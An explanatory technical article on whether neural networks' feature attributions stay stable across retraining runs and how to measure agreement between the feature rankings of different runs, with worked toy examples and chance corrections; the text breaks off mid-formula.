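# Whether neural networks rely on the same features after retraining, and how to measure it

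## What does it mean for a network to rely on a feature, and for that to be stable?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights from examples. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two training runs on the same data end with different weights, usually at about the same accuracy. To find out what a network has learned, people often compute an attribution, which scores how much each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to the output. These scores can differ considerably between two equally accurate networks. Researchers who study explanation stability measure such differences and look for their causes.

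Two models can rely on different features even when each fits the data perfectly. Suppose a dataset contains the same quantity twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every example, and the target equals that quantity. The linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then predicts perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. With weights (1, 0) it uses only the first copy, and with (0, 1) only the second. Weights of (3, −2) are just as accurate. No test set from the same source can distinguish these models, because their outputs differ only when $x_1 \neq x_2$. On the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

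So "this model relies on $x_1$" means that changing $x_1$ alone changes the model's output. The data don't determine which of these models training will produce, so the result depends on the random starting weights. Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but strong correlation can be enough to cause this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model whose features include income and debt-to-income ratio. Income can rank first in about half of 20 retrainings and the ratio in the other half.

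### What can differ between two runs

A retraining run is one complete training of the network, starting from fresh initial weights or from the same pretrained checkpoint. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, write the final weights as $\theta = T(\theta_0, D)$, where $\theta_0$ is the initial weights, $D$ is the training data and $T$ is the training procedure, including its random choices. An attribution for an input $x$ depends on both $x$ and the network's weights $\theta$, so changing $\theta_0$, $T$ or $D$ can change the attribution even when $x$ and the attribution method stay the same.

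Random seeds control the initial weights, the order of the training examples and, in many networks, which units dropout switches off at each training step. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates these three sources by training pools of 100 networks, varying one source and fixing the seeds for the other two. Two runs can also differ in their sample of training data or in their recipe (the architecture, optimiser or learning rate). *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classes the seed as an arbitrary choice because nobody knows its effect on the model until training is over. Developers can give reasons for their choice of architecture, but they have no reason to prefer one seed over another.

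### How the methods score a feature

A local attribution concerns one example, while a global attribution concerns a whole dataset and is often computed from local ones. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) sum the local scores over the training set. Other researchers average the scores' absolute values so that positive and negative scores don't cancel.

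The simplest local score is the input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. It can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output.

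Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input. If $p_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, and $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for feature $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(p_t)\,dt.$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in the example above $x$ gets a score of 1, the whole rise. The scores depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this for $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½ and a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to $x_2$. A comparison of two runs therefore has to use the same baseline for both, because otherwise the scores can differ even if the two networks compute the same function.

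SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes over the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in random order. Each new feature shifts the expected output, and its SHAP value is the average shift over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

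Here $d$ is the number of features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The interventional version of $v(S)$ draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version draws values that occur together with the known ones. The two versions can differ greatly when features are correlated, but are the same when features are independent.

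LIME switches parts of the input off at random, records the network's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, with more weight on the variants closest to the original input. Each part's score is its coefficient in that model. Occlusion, a cruder method, replaces one patch of the input with a neutral value and records how far the output drops, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{patch replaced}})$.

Permutation importance measures global reliance directly. It shuffles one feature's values among the examples, which destroys that feature's connection to the target, and compares the loss before and after. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the shuffled loss divided by the original loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss.

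Grad-CAM is for convolutional image networks. It usually uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of coarse maps $A^k$ of the image. It weights each map by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that map, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result highlights regions but cannot resolve single pixels.

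Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Some researchers also treat attention weights, the proportions in which a transformer mixes information from different words, as importance scores, although quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

The two-copy models show how much the scores depend on these definitions. The scores below are for the input (2, 2), with the baseline and both feature means at zero. All four models output 2 on this input.

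| Weights | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (3, −2) | (3, −2) | (6, −4) | (6, −4) | (1, 1) |

Observational SHAP gives the same result in every row because knowing one copy reveals the other. It is perfectly stable, but in the first row it gives half the credit to a feature with a weight of zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in real health records. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body-mass index, and observational SHAP still gave body-mass index some importance. The other three methods follow the weights, but they do so by testing what happens when one copy changes without the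 other. The training data contained no such cases, so it did not constrain how the model behaves in them.

Training can end at different sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should then be identical, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients and Integrated Gradients have this property, but they show that layer-wise relevance propagation does not in general. If two runs get different Integrated Gradients scores from the same baseline, the networks must therefore compute different functions, whereas different relevance-propagation scores might only reflect different weights computing the same function.

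### Many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman gave this situation its name in 2001, after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses tell incompatible stories about one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition of the Rashomon effect: many different descriptions "giving about the same minimum error rate". The Rashomon set turns this into mathematics. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, it is

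$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\},$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss in the class. For the two-copy data and $\epsilon = 0$ it is the whole line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$.

Fisher and colleagues look for the lowest and highest model reliance on a feature anywhere in this set. If the range is wide, a good model may rely on the feature heavily or hardly at all. They worked out how to compute the range for linear and kernel models and left neural networks as an open problem. Apicella and colleagues instead use an empirical Rashomon set. They train many networks and keep those whose accuracy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one's, with $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. This set can only contain networks that the chosen training procedure reaches. An equally good network that ignores some feature may exist even if no seed leads to it, so agreement within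 the empirical set is weak evidence of agreement within the full one.

Breiman's phrase refers to the number of good models. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, also requires that the models process the data in substantially different ways. It is better to keep these ideas separate, as Apicella and colleagues do by distinguishing three facts about a Rashomon set: how many good models it holds, whether they make different predictions for individual inputs, and whether they use different evidence for the same prediction. The two-copy set has infinitely many models that agree on every prediction the data could test but can use very different evidence.

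In real networks the number of good models is also a poor guide to the rest. On tabular data, Apicella and colleagues mostly found fewer networks within tolerance when they varied the initial weights than when they varied data order or dropout, yet those fewer networks disagreed on more inputs. This is the more striking because of how they measure disagreement. Their "ambiguity" is the share of test inputs on which at least two networks in the set predict different classes, so adding a network can raise it and can never lower it. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and typically stayed under 20% on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. (Two typical CIFAR-10 networks disagree less often than that, since one dissenter among a hundred is enough to make an input count.)

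The evidence comes from comparing attributions only where two networks predict the same class for the same input, and counting how many of the top-scoring features the two have in common. A low count shows that the scores attribute the same decision to different features, but it doesn't prove that the networks work by different mechanisms.

### Stable under what?

Many papers instead use "stability" to mean that small changes to the input of a fixed network cause only small changes in the scores. One version requires a constant $C$ such that $\|\phi(x) - \phi(z)\| \le C\|x - z\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $z$. This property does not guarantee stability under retraining. In the two-copy example, the Integrated Gradients scores $w_ix_i$ change smoothly with the input for every model on the line, but retraining with a new seed can move all the credit from one copy to the other.

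A stable attribution is not necessarily correct. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, and guided backpropagation still produced much the same maps. Such a method should do very well in a retraining test because it barely depends on the network.

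Gan and colleagues accept that stability is not enough for reliability, by which they mean closeness to the true interpretation, but they consider it necessary. Whether it is necessary depends on what the interpretation is supposed to describe. In the table above, the scores (2, 0) and (0, 2) have nothing in common, yet each is correct for its own model.

### Two reasons to want an explanation

Someone studying which features a network relies on may want to describe a particular deployed network, or may use the network only as a tool for learning which features matter in the data. Chen and colleagues call these goals being true to the model and being true to the data, and they tested both with linear models.

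In the first case, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than the observational one, as expected, because changing a feature the model ignores doesn't change its prediction. In the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

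An explanation can change after retraining because the network itself changed, even if the attribution method works correctly. If a bank retrains its network and the main reason for refusing an applicant changes from income to debt ratio, both explanations may be accurate, each for its own network. The change is still a practical problem, because advice to the applicant may no longer apply after the next retraining.

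For someone studying the data, variation between runs is measurement error. Woerl and colleagues, for example, describe training a classifier on tissue images to find which visible features predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. The initial weights have nothing to do with the tumour, so whatever they contribute to the map is noise, and a laboratory that follows up the highlights from a single run is partly following up effects of the random seed. Woerl and colleagues therefore average the maps over many runs. In the two-copy example, averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1, 1), which is a fair account of the data but does not match either model.

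## How is agreement between two runs' important features measured?

A retraining experiment produces an importance score for every feature in every run. To measure how similar two runs are, researchers usually rank the features by score and reduce the two rankings to a single number. There are many ways to do this, and two reasonable methods can lead to opposite conclusions about which runs are most alike.

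Six features and three runs are enough to show it. From most to least important, the runs rank the features as follows:

- Run 1: A, B, C, D, E, F
- Run 2: C, B, A, D, E, F
- Run 3: A, B, D, C, E, F

Run 2 has the same top three features as run 1, but in reverse order. Run 3 starts with A and B like run 1, but has D third instead of C. Which of them is closer to run 1 depends on whether membership of the top three matters more than order.

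(Feature A is the same input in every run, so the rankings line up by themselves. Internal features have no fixed identity of this kind, and researchers must match them between networks first.)

### Overlap among the top features

Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs. The two simplest measures are

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}.$$

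With $k = 3$, the overlap and the Jaccard similarity both equal 1 for runs 1 and 2. Runs 1 and 3 have two features in common, out of four that appear in either set, so their overlap is 0.667 and their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. For a single pair of sets, either measure can be calculated from the other, because Jaccard equals overlap / (2 − overlap). But a reader can't convert a published average of one into an average of the other. If two runs agree completely on one image and not at all on another, the mean overlap and the mean Jaccard are both 0.5. If they agree on half the features of each image, the mean overlap is still 0.5 but the mean Jaccard is 0.333.

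Neither measure depends on the order within the top $k$. Average overlap does, because it computes the overlap at every depth from 1 to $k$ and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{AO} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i, \qquad a_i = \text{top-}i\text{ overlap}.$$

For runs 1 and 2 the overlaps are 0, 0.5 and 1, so AO is 0.5. For runs 1 and 3 they are 1, 1 and 0.667, so AO is 0.889. A feature ranked first in both runs counts at every depth, so it adds 0.611 to AO, while one ranked third in both adds only 0.111.

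Rank-biased overlap (RBO) continues down the whole list with weights that shrink geometrically. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe its usual job, which is comparing the results of search engines. It is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p^{\,i-1} a_i,$$

where the "persistence" $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. At $p = 0.5$, half the weight falls on the single question of whether the two top features are the same. At $p = 0.9$ it is a tenth. Since the six-feature lists agree completely from the sixth place on, $a_i$ stays at 1 from there. RBO for runs 1 and 2 is then 0.375 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.855 at $p = 0.9$, which is a large change for a setting that many readers will skip over. For runs 1 and 3 it is 0.958 and 0.973.

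### What practitioners count as disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would consider two explanations of one prediction to disagree. Of these, 21 said when the top features differ, 19 when features have opposite signs, 18 when the top features are in a different order, and 16 when two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score, are in a different order. The interviews concerned different attribution methods applied to the same model, but the measures based on them work equally well for comparing one method's results across two runs.

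There are six. "Feature agreement" is top-$k$ overlap under another name. "Rank agreement" counts only the features that are in both top-$k$ sets and hold the same position:

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in T_1 \cap T_2 : R_1(f) = R_2(f)\}|}{k},$$

where $R_1(f)$ is the rank of feature $f$ in run 1. This is very strict. If run 2 put F first and left everything else in order (F, A, B, C, D, E), its top three would still have two features in common with run 1, but rank agreement would be zero because every feature had moved down one place.

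"Sign agreement" replaces the condition on ranks with one on direction:

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in T_1 \cap T_2 : \operatorname{sign}\phi_1(f) = \operatorname{sign}\phi_2(f)\}|}{k}.$$

Here $\phi_1(f)$ is the attribution of $f$ in run 1. If A raises the output in run 1 and lowers it in run 2, while B and C keep their signs, the sign agreement is 0.667 even though the overlap is 1. Signed rank agreement requires a feature to have the same position and sign in both runs. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of any set of features the user chooses, including all of them.

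None of the six measures uses the size of the scores, and 24 of the 25 interviewees said that sizes from different methods are not comparable. That is a weaker reason to ignore size when both runs use the same method, but ranking still helps because one network may produce larger outputs, and so larger attributions, than the other. However, in a ranking, a swap between features scoring 0.41 and 0.40 counts as much as a swap between features scoring 0.9 and 0.1.

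### Correlation over the whole ranking

Spearman's rho depends on how far each feature moves, and Kendall's tau on how many pairs of features change order. For $d$ features without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_f \bigl(R_1(f) - R_2(f)\bigr)^2}{d(d^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both runs and $D$ the number in opposite order. Both measures run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings.

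Between runs 1 and 2, A and C each move two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and rho is 0.771. Three of the fifteen pairs (AB, AC and BC) change order, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Between runs 1 and 3, only the pair CD changes order, so rho is 0.943 and tau is 0.867. Because rho squares the moves, one long move can lower it more than several short ones. The ranking B, A, D, C, F, E also differs from run 1 in the order of three pairs, so it has the same tau as run 2, but its rho is higher, at 0.829.

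Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that two runs rank in the same order, which is 0.8 and 0.933 in the two comparisons. Without ties, tau is twice this share minus 1. The flip rate of a pair of features is the share of many runs that rank the pair in the less common order. Here, A and C have a flip rate of one third, since C ranks above A only in run 2. If a pair has flip rate $q$, two new runs will order it differently with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most one half, when $q$ is one half.

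Kendall's measure also has a top-$k$ version, which Gan and colleagues use alongside Jaccard and average overlap. It is a distance, so lower values mean more agreement. It goes through every pair of features that appear in either top-$k$ list and adds

- 1 if the two lists order the pair differently, where a feature missing from a list counts as below everything in it;
- 1 if each feature appears in only one list, and not the same list;
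- a penalty $p$, often 0 or ½, if both features appear in one list and neither in the other, because their order in the other list is then unknown.

Runs 1 and 2 are at distance 3 because they have the same top three features, and all three pairs of those features change order. Runs 1 and 3 are at distance 1 because only the pair C and D changes order. The table compares the measures and gives each one's average for two random rankings of six features.

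| Measure ($k=3$) | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.365 |
| Rank agreement | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Average overlap | 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.333 |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.328 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.771 | 0.943 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 0.867 | 0 |
| Top-3 Kendall distance, $p=½$ | 3 | 1 | 5.4 |

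Run 2 is closer to run 1 by overlap and Jaccard, but run 3 is closer by every measure that depends on order. Either answer can be right, depending on how the features will be used. A laboratory that will follow up three features, regardless of their order, would do the same experiments after run 1 as after run 2. A bank that tells applicants the main reason for a refusal would give the same reason after runs 1 and 3, but a different one after run 2.

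Some researchers measure stability by training a classifier to tell two networks' attributions apart or computing a signal-to-noise ratio across many runs, rather than comparing rankings in pairs.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

The last column of the table is important for interpreting the overlap scores. Half of all random rankings of six features would have an overlap of at least 0.667 with run 1, so a score of 0.667 is weak evidence of agreement.

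If run 2 ranks the $d$ features at random, each of run 1's top $k$ has a probability of $k/d$ of landing in run 2's top $k$, so the average overlap is $k/d$. Krishna and colleagues compare explanations on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, using $k = 5$. Random rankings would score 0.714 on average, and no pair of rankings can score below 0.6, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. They treat feature agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, but on this dataset that threshold is barely above the 0.714 expected by chance.

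It is a common mistake to think that chance agreement grows with the number of features even when $k/d$ stays the same. Apicella and colleagues suggest that incidental agreement is likelier on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 of 3,072 pixel values, than on a table where it contains a handful of columns. Two random maps are indeed almost certain to have *some* values in common when each selects 307. But the expected overlap is 10% in both cases, and only the spread around it differs. Its standard deviation is

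$$\frac{1 - k/d}{\sqrt{d-1}},$$

or about 1.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, against 20 points for a table with 21 columns and $k = 2$. So an overlap of 20% would be far above chance on the images and unremarkable on the table.

High scores in real attribution maps tend to cluster, unlike in a random ordering of pixels, and photographs often show their subject near the centre. Two maps can therefore exceed $k/d$ just because both favour the centre. The agreement between maps of unrelated images would be a stricter baseline.

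RBO also has a chance level, which is $(1-p^d)/\bigl(d(1-p)\bigr)$ for two complete rankings of the same $d$ items. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) used RBO with $p = 0.5$ to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, with segments of the prompt's text as the features. For LLaMA 3 8B, four attribution methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43. How far these scores are above chance depends on the number of segments, because the chance level is 0.33 with six segments and 0.10 with twenty.

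### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva's index subtracts the expected overlap and rescales the rest so that identical sets still score 1. With $r = |T_1 \cap T_2|$,

$$\frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{\text{overlap} - k/d}{1 - k/d}.$$

Runs 1 and 2 score (3 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5) = 1. Runs 1 and 3 score (2 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5) = 0.333, half their raw overlap. Random rankings score 0 on average, whatever $k$ and $d$ are.

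The index needs the same $k$ in every run. That is a problem if "important" means, say, every feature with a score above some threshold. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, looked for a measure without this limit. Their subject was the choice of a subset of features from resampled data, but the mathematics applies equally to top-$k$ sets from different seeds. They require five properties of a stability measure:

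1. It has a value for any collection of feature sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. It falls strictly as the selection of each feature becomes more variable.
3. Fixed constants bound it, whatever the number of features.
4. It reaches its maximum if and only if all the sets are identical.
5. Its expected value is constant, conveniently zero, when every run selects features at random.

One study checked 15 published stability measures against five desirable properties and found none that had all five. The Jaccard index and the closely related Dice index each lack only correction for chance agreement. In a simulation that selected features purely at random from a set of ten, the Dice score rose steadily as the selected sets grew.

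Their own measure starts from how often each feature is selected. Suppose $M$ runs select feature $f$ with frequency $\hat p_f$ and select $\bar k$ features on average. Then

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f).$$

The numerator is the average variance of the selections, and the denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. In the example, all three runs select A and B, two select C, one selects D, and none selects E or F. Only C and D have any variance, ⅓ each, so the average over the six features is 0.111. The denominator is 0.25, so $\hat\Phi = 1 - 0.111/0.25 = 0.556$. When $k$ is fixed, as here, $\hat\Phi$ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of runs (1, 0.333 and 0.333).

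The formula also gives a confidence interval. Nogueira and colleagues compute one contribution per run and base the interval on the variation between runs. Treating pairs of runs as independent observations would make the interval far too narrow, because 100 runs give 4,950 pairs. For the three toy runs, the 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.79, though it relies on a large-sample approximation that three runs can hardly justify. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a rough scale from research on agreement between doctors, in which values below 0.4 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, so this interval extends from poor to excellent.

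Rho and tau need no correction, as random rankings already average zero. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho to Measure the Stability*, prove that the average rho over all pairs of runs is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average variance of a feature's rank}}{(d^2-1)/12},$$

so it has the same form as $\hat\Phi$, with ranks in place of selections. The three pairs of toy runs have rhos of 0.771, 0.943 and 0.6, and both routes give an average of 0.771. Single pairs can have a rho of −1, but the average over many runs can't fall far below zero, because the runs can't all be reversals of each other.

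A composite score can give credit for chance agreement. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, which measures stability when the input image changes, converts rho to $(\rho+1)/2$, so a random ordering gets 0.5. It then averages this value with top-$k$ Jaccard and SSIM, an image-similarity index. A random ordering therefore adds 0.167 to the final score through the rho term alone. LIME scored 0.28 on rotated CIFAR-10 images, but it is hard to tell how much of that reflects agreement beyond chance.

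### Choosing k

In the six-feature example, whether run 2 or run 3 matches run 1 better under top-$k$ overlap depends on $k$. For $k$ from 1 to 4, run 2's overlaps with run 1 are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and run 3's are 1, 1, 0.667 and 1. Run 2 is the better match only at $k = 3$, because run 3 swaps the features that run 1 ranks third and fourth.

Larger sets also overlap more by chance, and at $k = d$ the overlap is always 1. Rank agreement usually falls as $k$ grows. Krishna and colleagues found this on COMPAS, since features further down the list are less likely to hold exactly the same place. To guard against this dependence on $k$, a study can report several values, as Apicella and colleagues did with the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features. The overlaps rose with $k$, but the order of their training conditions mostly stayed the same, so their comparisons between conditions do not depend on a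 single threshold.

Using all the features doesn't avoid the problem, because rho over thousands of pixels mostly reflects how the unimportant ones are ordered. If two runs rank 100 features and agree exactly on the first ten places but order the other ninety at random, perhaps because the scores there are all close to zero, their expected rho is only 0.27, although they agree on everything that matters. If instead the two rankings differ only in that the features in places 1–10 trade places with those in 11–20, rho is 0.988, but the top tens have no feature in common.

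Local attributions can be compared between runs on each example or through each run's global ranking of features. Suppose run 1 relies on feature A for half the examples and on feature B for the other half, while run 2 relies on B for the first half and A for the second. The global rankings match, but the most important feature differs on every example.

With so many measures available, a researcher can easily end up with whichever one makes a method look stable. Nogueira and colleagues raise this concern about feature selection, and it applies equally to retraining experiments. It is sensible to fix the measure and $k$ before looking at the results.

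### Ties and zeros

Many attribution methods give a score of exactly zero to many features. Grad-CAM, for example, sets negative values to zero. Software that ranks features often leaves these ties in column order, which is the same in every run.

Suppose run 1 gives all the credit to feature A, run 2 gives it all to feature F, and every other score is zero. Software that breaks ties by column order will rank the features A, B, C, D, E, F in run 1 and F, A, B, C, D, E in run 2. The top-3 overlap is then 0.667, even though the runs share no important feature. Corsi and Urbano found the same inflation in search results when they broke ties by document ID. Breaking ties at random removes the bias but adds noise. In this example, it gives an average overlap of 0.48, about the chance level.

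Corsi and Urbano distinguish three ways to treat ties, which correspond to different meanings. If tied features really are equally important, they should share a rank. If there is a true order that the scores fail to reveal, one can average over all possible orders, which suits a comparison with a trusted reference ranking. If neither ranking is a reference, one can correct for the information that the ties remove. This last case fits two retraining runs, and for Kendall's tau it leads to

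$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - t_1)(P - t_2)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each run. In the example, ten of the fifteen pairs are tied in each run. Only the pair AF has an order in both, and that order is reversed, so $\tau_b = -1/5 = -0.2$. One can also count just the features with nonzero scores as selected. The measure of Nogueira and colleagues allows this, and also gives −0.2.

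Features should sometimes be tied in an importance ranking. Caraker and colleagues show that averaging attributions over more and more models leads to ties between interchangeable correlated features. A measure that forces an order on such features would show instability even though the averaged scores are stable.

### Signed or absolute scores

Krishna and colleagues choose the top $k$ features by the absolute value of their attributions, because a feature with an attribution of −3 may matter more than one with +1. Ranking by signed value would put the −3 below the +1. However, absolute values ignore sign, so a feature that goes from +3 to −3 after retraining appears unchanged.

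Checking signs separately solves this. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) compares explanations of two models that make the same prediction. It first computes the percentage of attributions whose signs differ, excludes attribution methods for which this percentage exceeds a threshold, and then computes Kendall's tau for the rest. The sign check is meaningless for methods that output absolute values, such as some gradient maps.

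The same paper rejects cosine similarity, which compares the scores themselves, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. This objection is strange because Kendall's tau is also close to zero for almost all random rankings of many features, and real agreement is easier to detect when chance values cluster tightly.

### Credit for close substitutes

All the measures so far count two nearly identical features as entirely different. If C and D are the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, runs 1 and 3 rely on the same information, but their Jaccard similarity is still 0.5.

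Group-Jaccard, which *MCIR* (2026) uses, addresses this by grouping correlated features and comparing the groups in each run's top $k$. If C and D form a group, runs 1 and 3 both contain A, B and the group CD, so their score rises from 0.5 to 1. Grouping can also lower the score. If A and B are the near-copies, run 1 contains the groups AB and C, and run 3 contains AB and D. The score then drops to 0.333 because A and B count as one match instead of two, while C and D still differ.

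This happens in practice. *MCIR* tested rankings of 561 features from smartphone motion sensors, and in one comparison the exact Jaccard was 0.787 and the group version 0.742. The threshold matters as well. As the correlation needed to join a group went from 0.60 to 0.85, the group score of one attribution method varied between 0.43 and 0.52, without a steady trend. (These tests explained one fixed random forest from smaller samples of data, so they show how the measure behaves and say nothing about retrained networks.)

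Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, extended $\hat\Phi$ so that credit can be gradual. Their version replaces the sum of variances with

$$\sum_{f,g} c_{fg}\,\operatorname{cov}(z_f, z_g),$$

where $z_f$ is 1 in runs that select $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_{fg}$ is the similarity of features $f$ and $g$, with $c_{ff} = 1$. It divides this by the value of the same sum under random selection. When D replaces C, their selections have a negative covariance, which cancels part of the variance. For the three toy runs, stability rises from 0.556 if C and D are unrelated to 0.906 if their similarity is 0.8, and to 1 if they are perfect substitutes. No hard threshold is necessary, but someone still has to choose the similarities.

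Another option is to score groups of features instead of individual ones. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) proposes BlockCIR, which scores each group directly rather than dividing credit among near-duplicates. The groups can come from expert knowledge, from clustering the data, or from the model (image patches, for example). Ordinary overlap and rank measures then apply to the groups.

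Replacing one feature with another from the same group should count as agreement if the explanation is meant to describe the data, but not if it is meant to describe one particular network, because a group score would then hide a real change. Reporting both the exact and the grouped score serves both purposes, and a large gap between them suggests that the runs rely on different members of the same groups.

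| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do two runs select the same $k$ features? | Top-k overlap, Jaccard | Chance gives an overlap of $k/d$ |
| Do they agree more than chance would produce? | Kuncheva's index | Needs the same $k$ in both runs |
| How consistent are many runs, even with sets of different sizes? | $\hat\Phi$ of Nogueira and colleagues | Depends on the rule for selecting features |
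| Do the highest places agree? | Average overlap, RBO | Depends on $k$ or $p$, and has its own chance level |
| Does each top feature keep its exact place? | Rank agreement | One new feature can shift all the others |
| Do the top features push the output the same way? | Sign agreement | Needs signed scores |
| Is the whole ranking similar? | Spearman's rho | Unimportant features can dominate |
| How often do two runs order a pair of features the same way? | Kendall's tau, or $\tau_b$ with ties | Unimportant pairs count as much as important ones |
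| How unstable is the order of one particular pair? | Flip rate | Needs many runs |
| Is the order within the top $k$ similar, including features that drop out? | Top-k Kendall distance | Depends on the penalty $p$ |
| Do the runs select from the same groups of correlated features? | Group-Jaccard | Depends on the grouping, and can be lower than exact Jaccard |
| How stable is the selection if substitutes earn partial credit? | Measure of Sechidis and colleagues | Someone must choose the similarities |

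## How can a change in the network be told apart from noise in the measurement?

Some attribution methods give slightly different scores each time someone runs them, even on the same network. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, is one of them. It samples the combinations of known and unknown features when there are too many to go through, and usually fills in the unknown features from a small "background" sample of data rows instead of the whole dataset. So if the ranking changes after retraining, the network may have changed, or KernelSHAP may only have drawn a different sample. (Plain gradients, and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, involve no sampling and avoid this problem.)

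Repeating the attribution on the same network separates the two causes. Let $a_{mr}$ be a feature's score in repeat $r$ on network $m$:

$$a_{mr} = \mu + u_m + e_{mr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all networks, $u_m$ is the amount by which network $m$ differs from that average, and $e_{mr}$ is estimator noise. If the noise is independent between repeats, and each network's score is the average of $R$ repeats, then the variance observed between runs is

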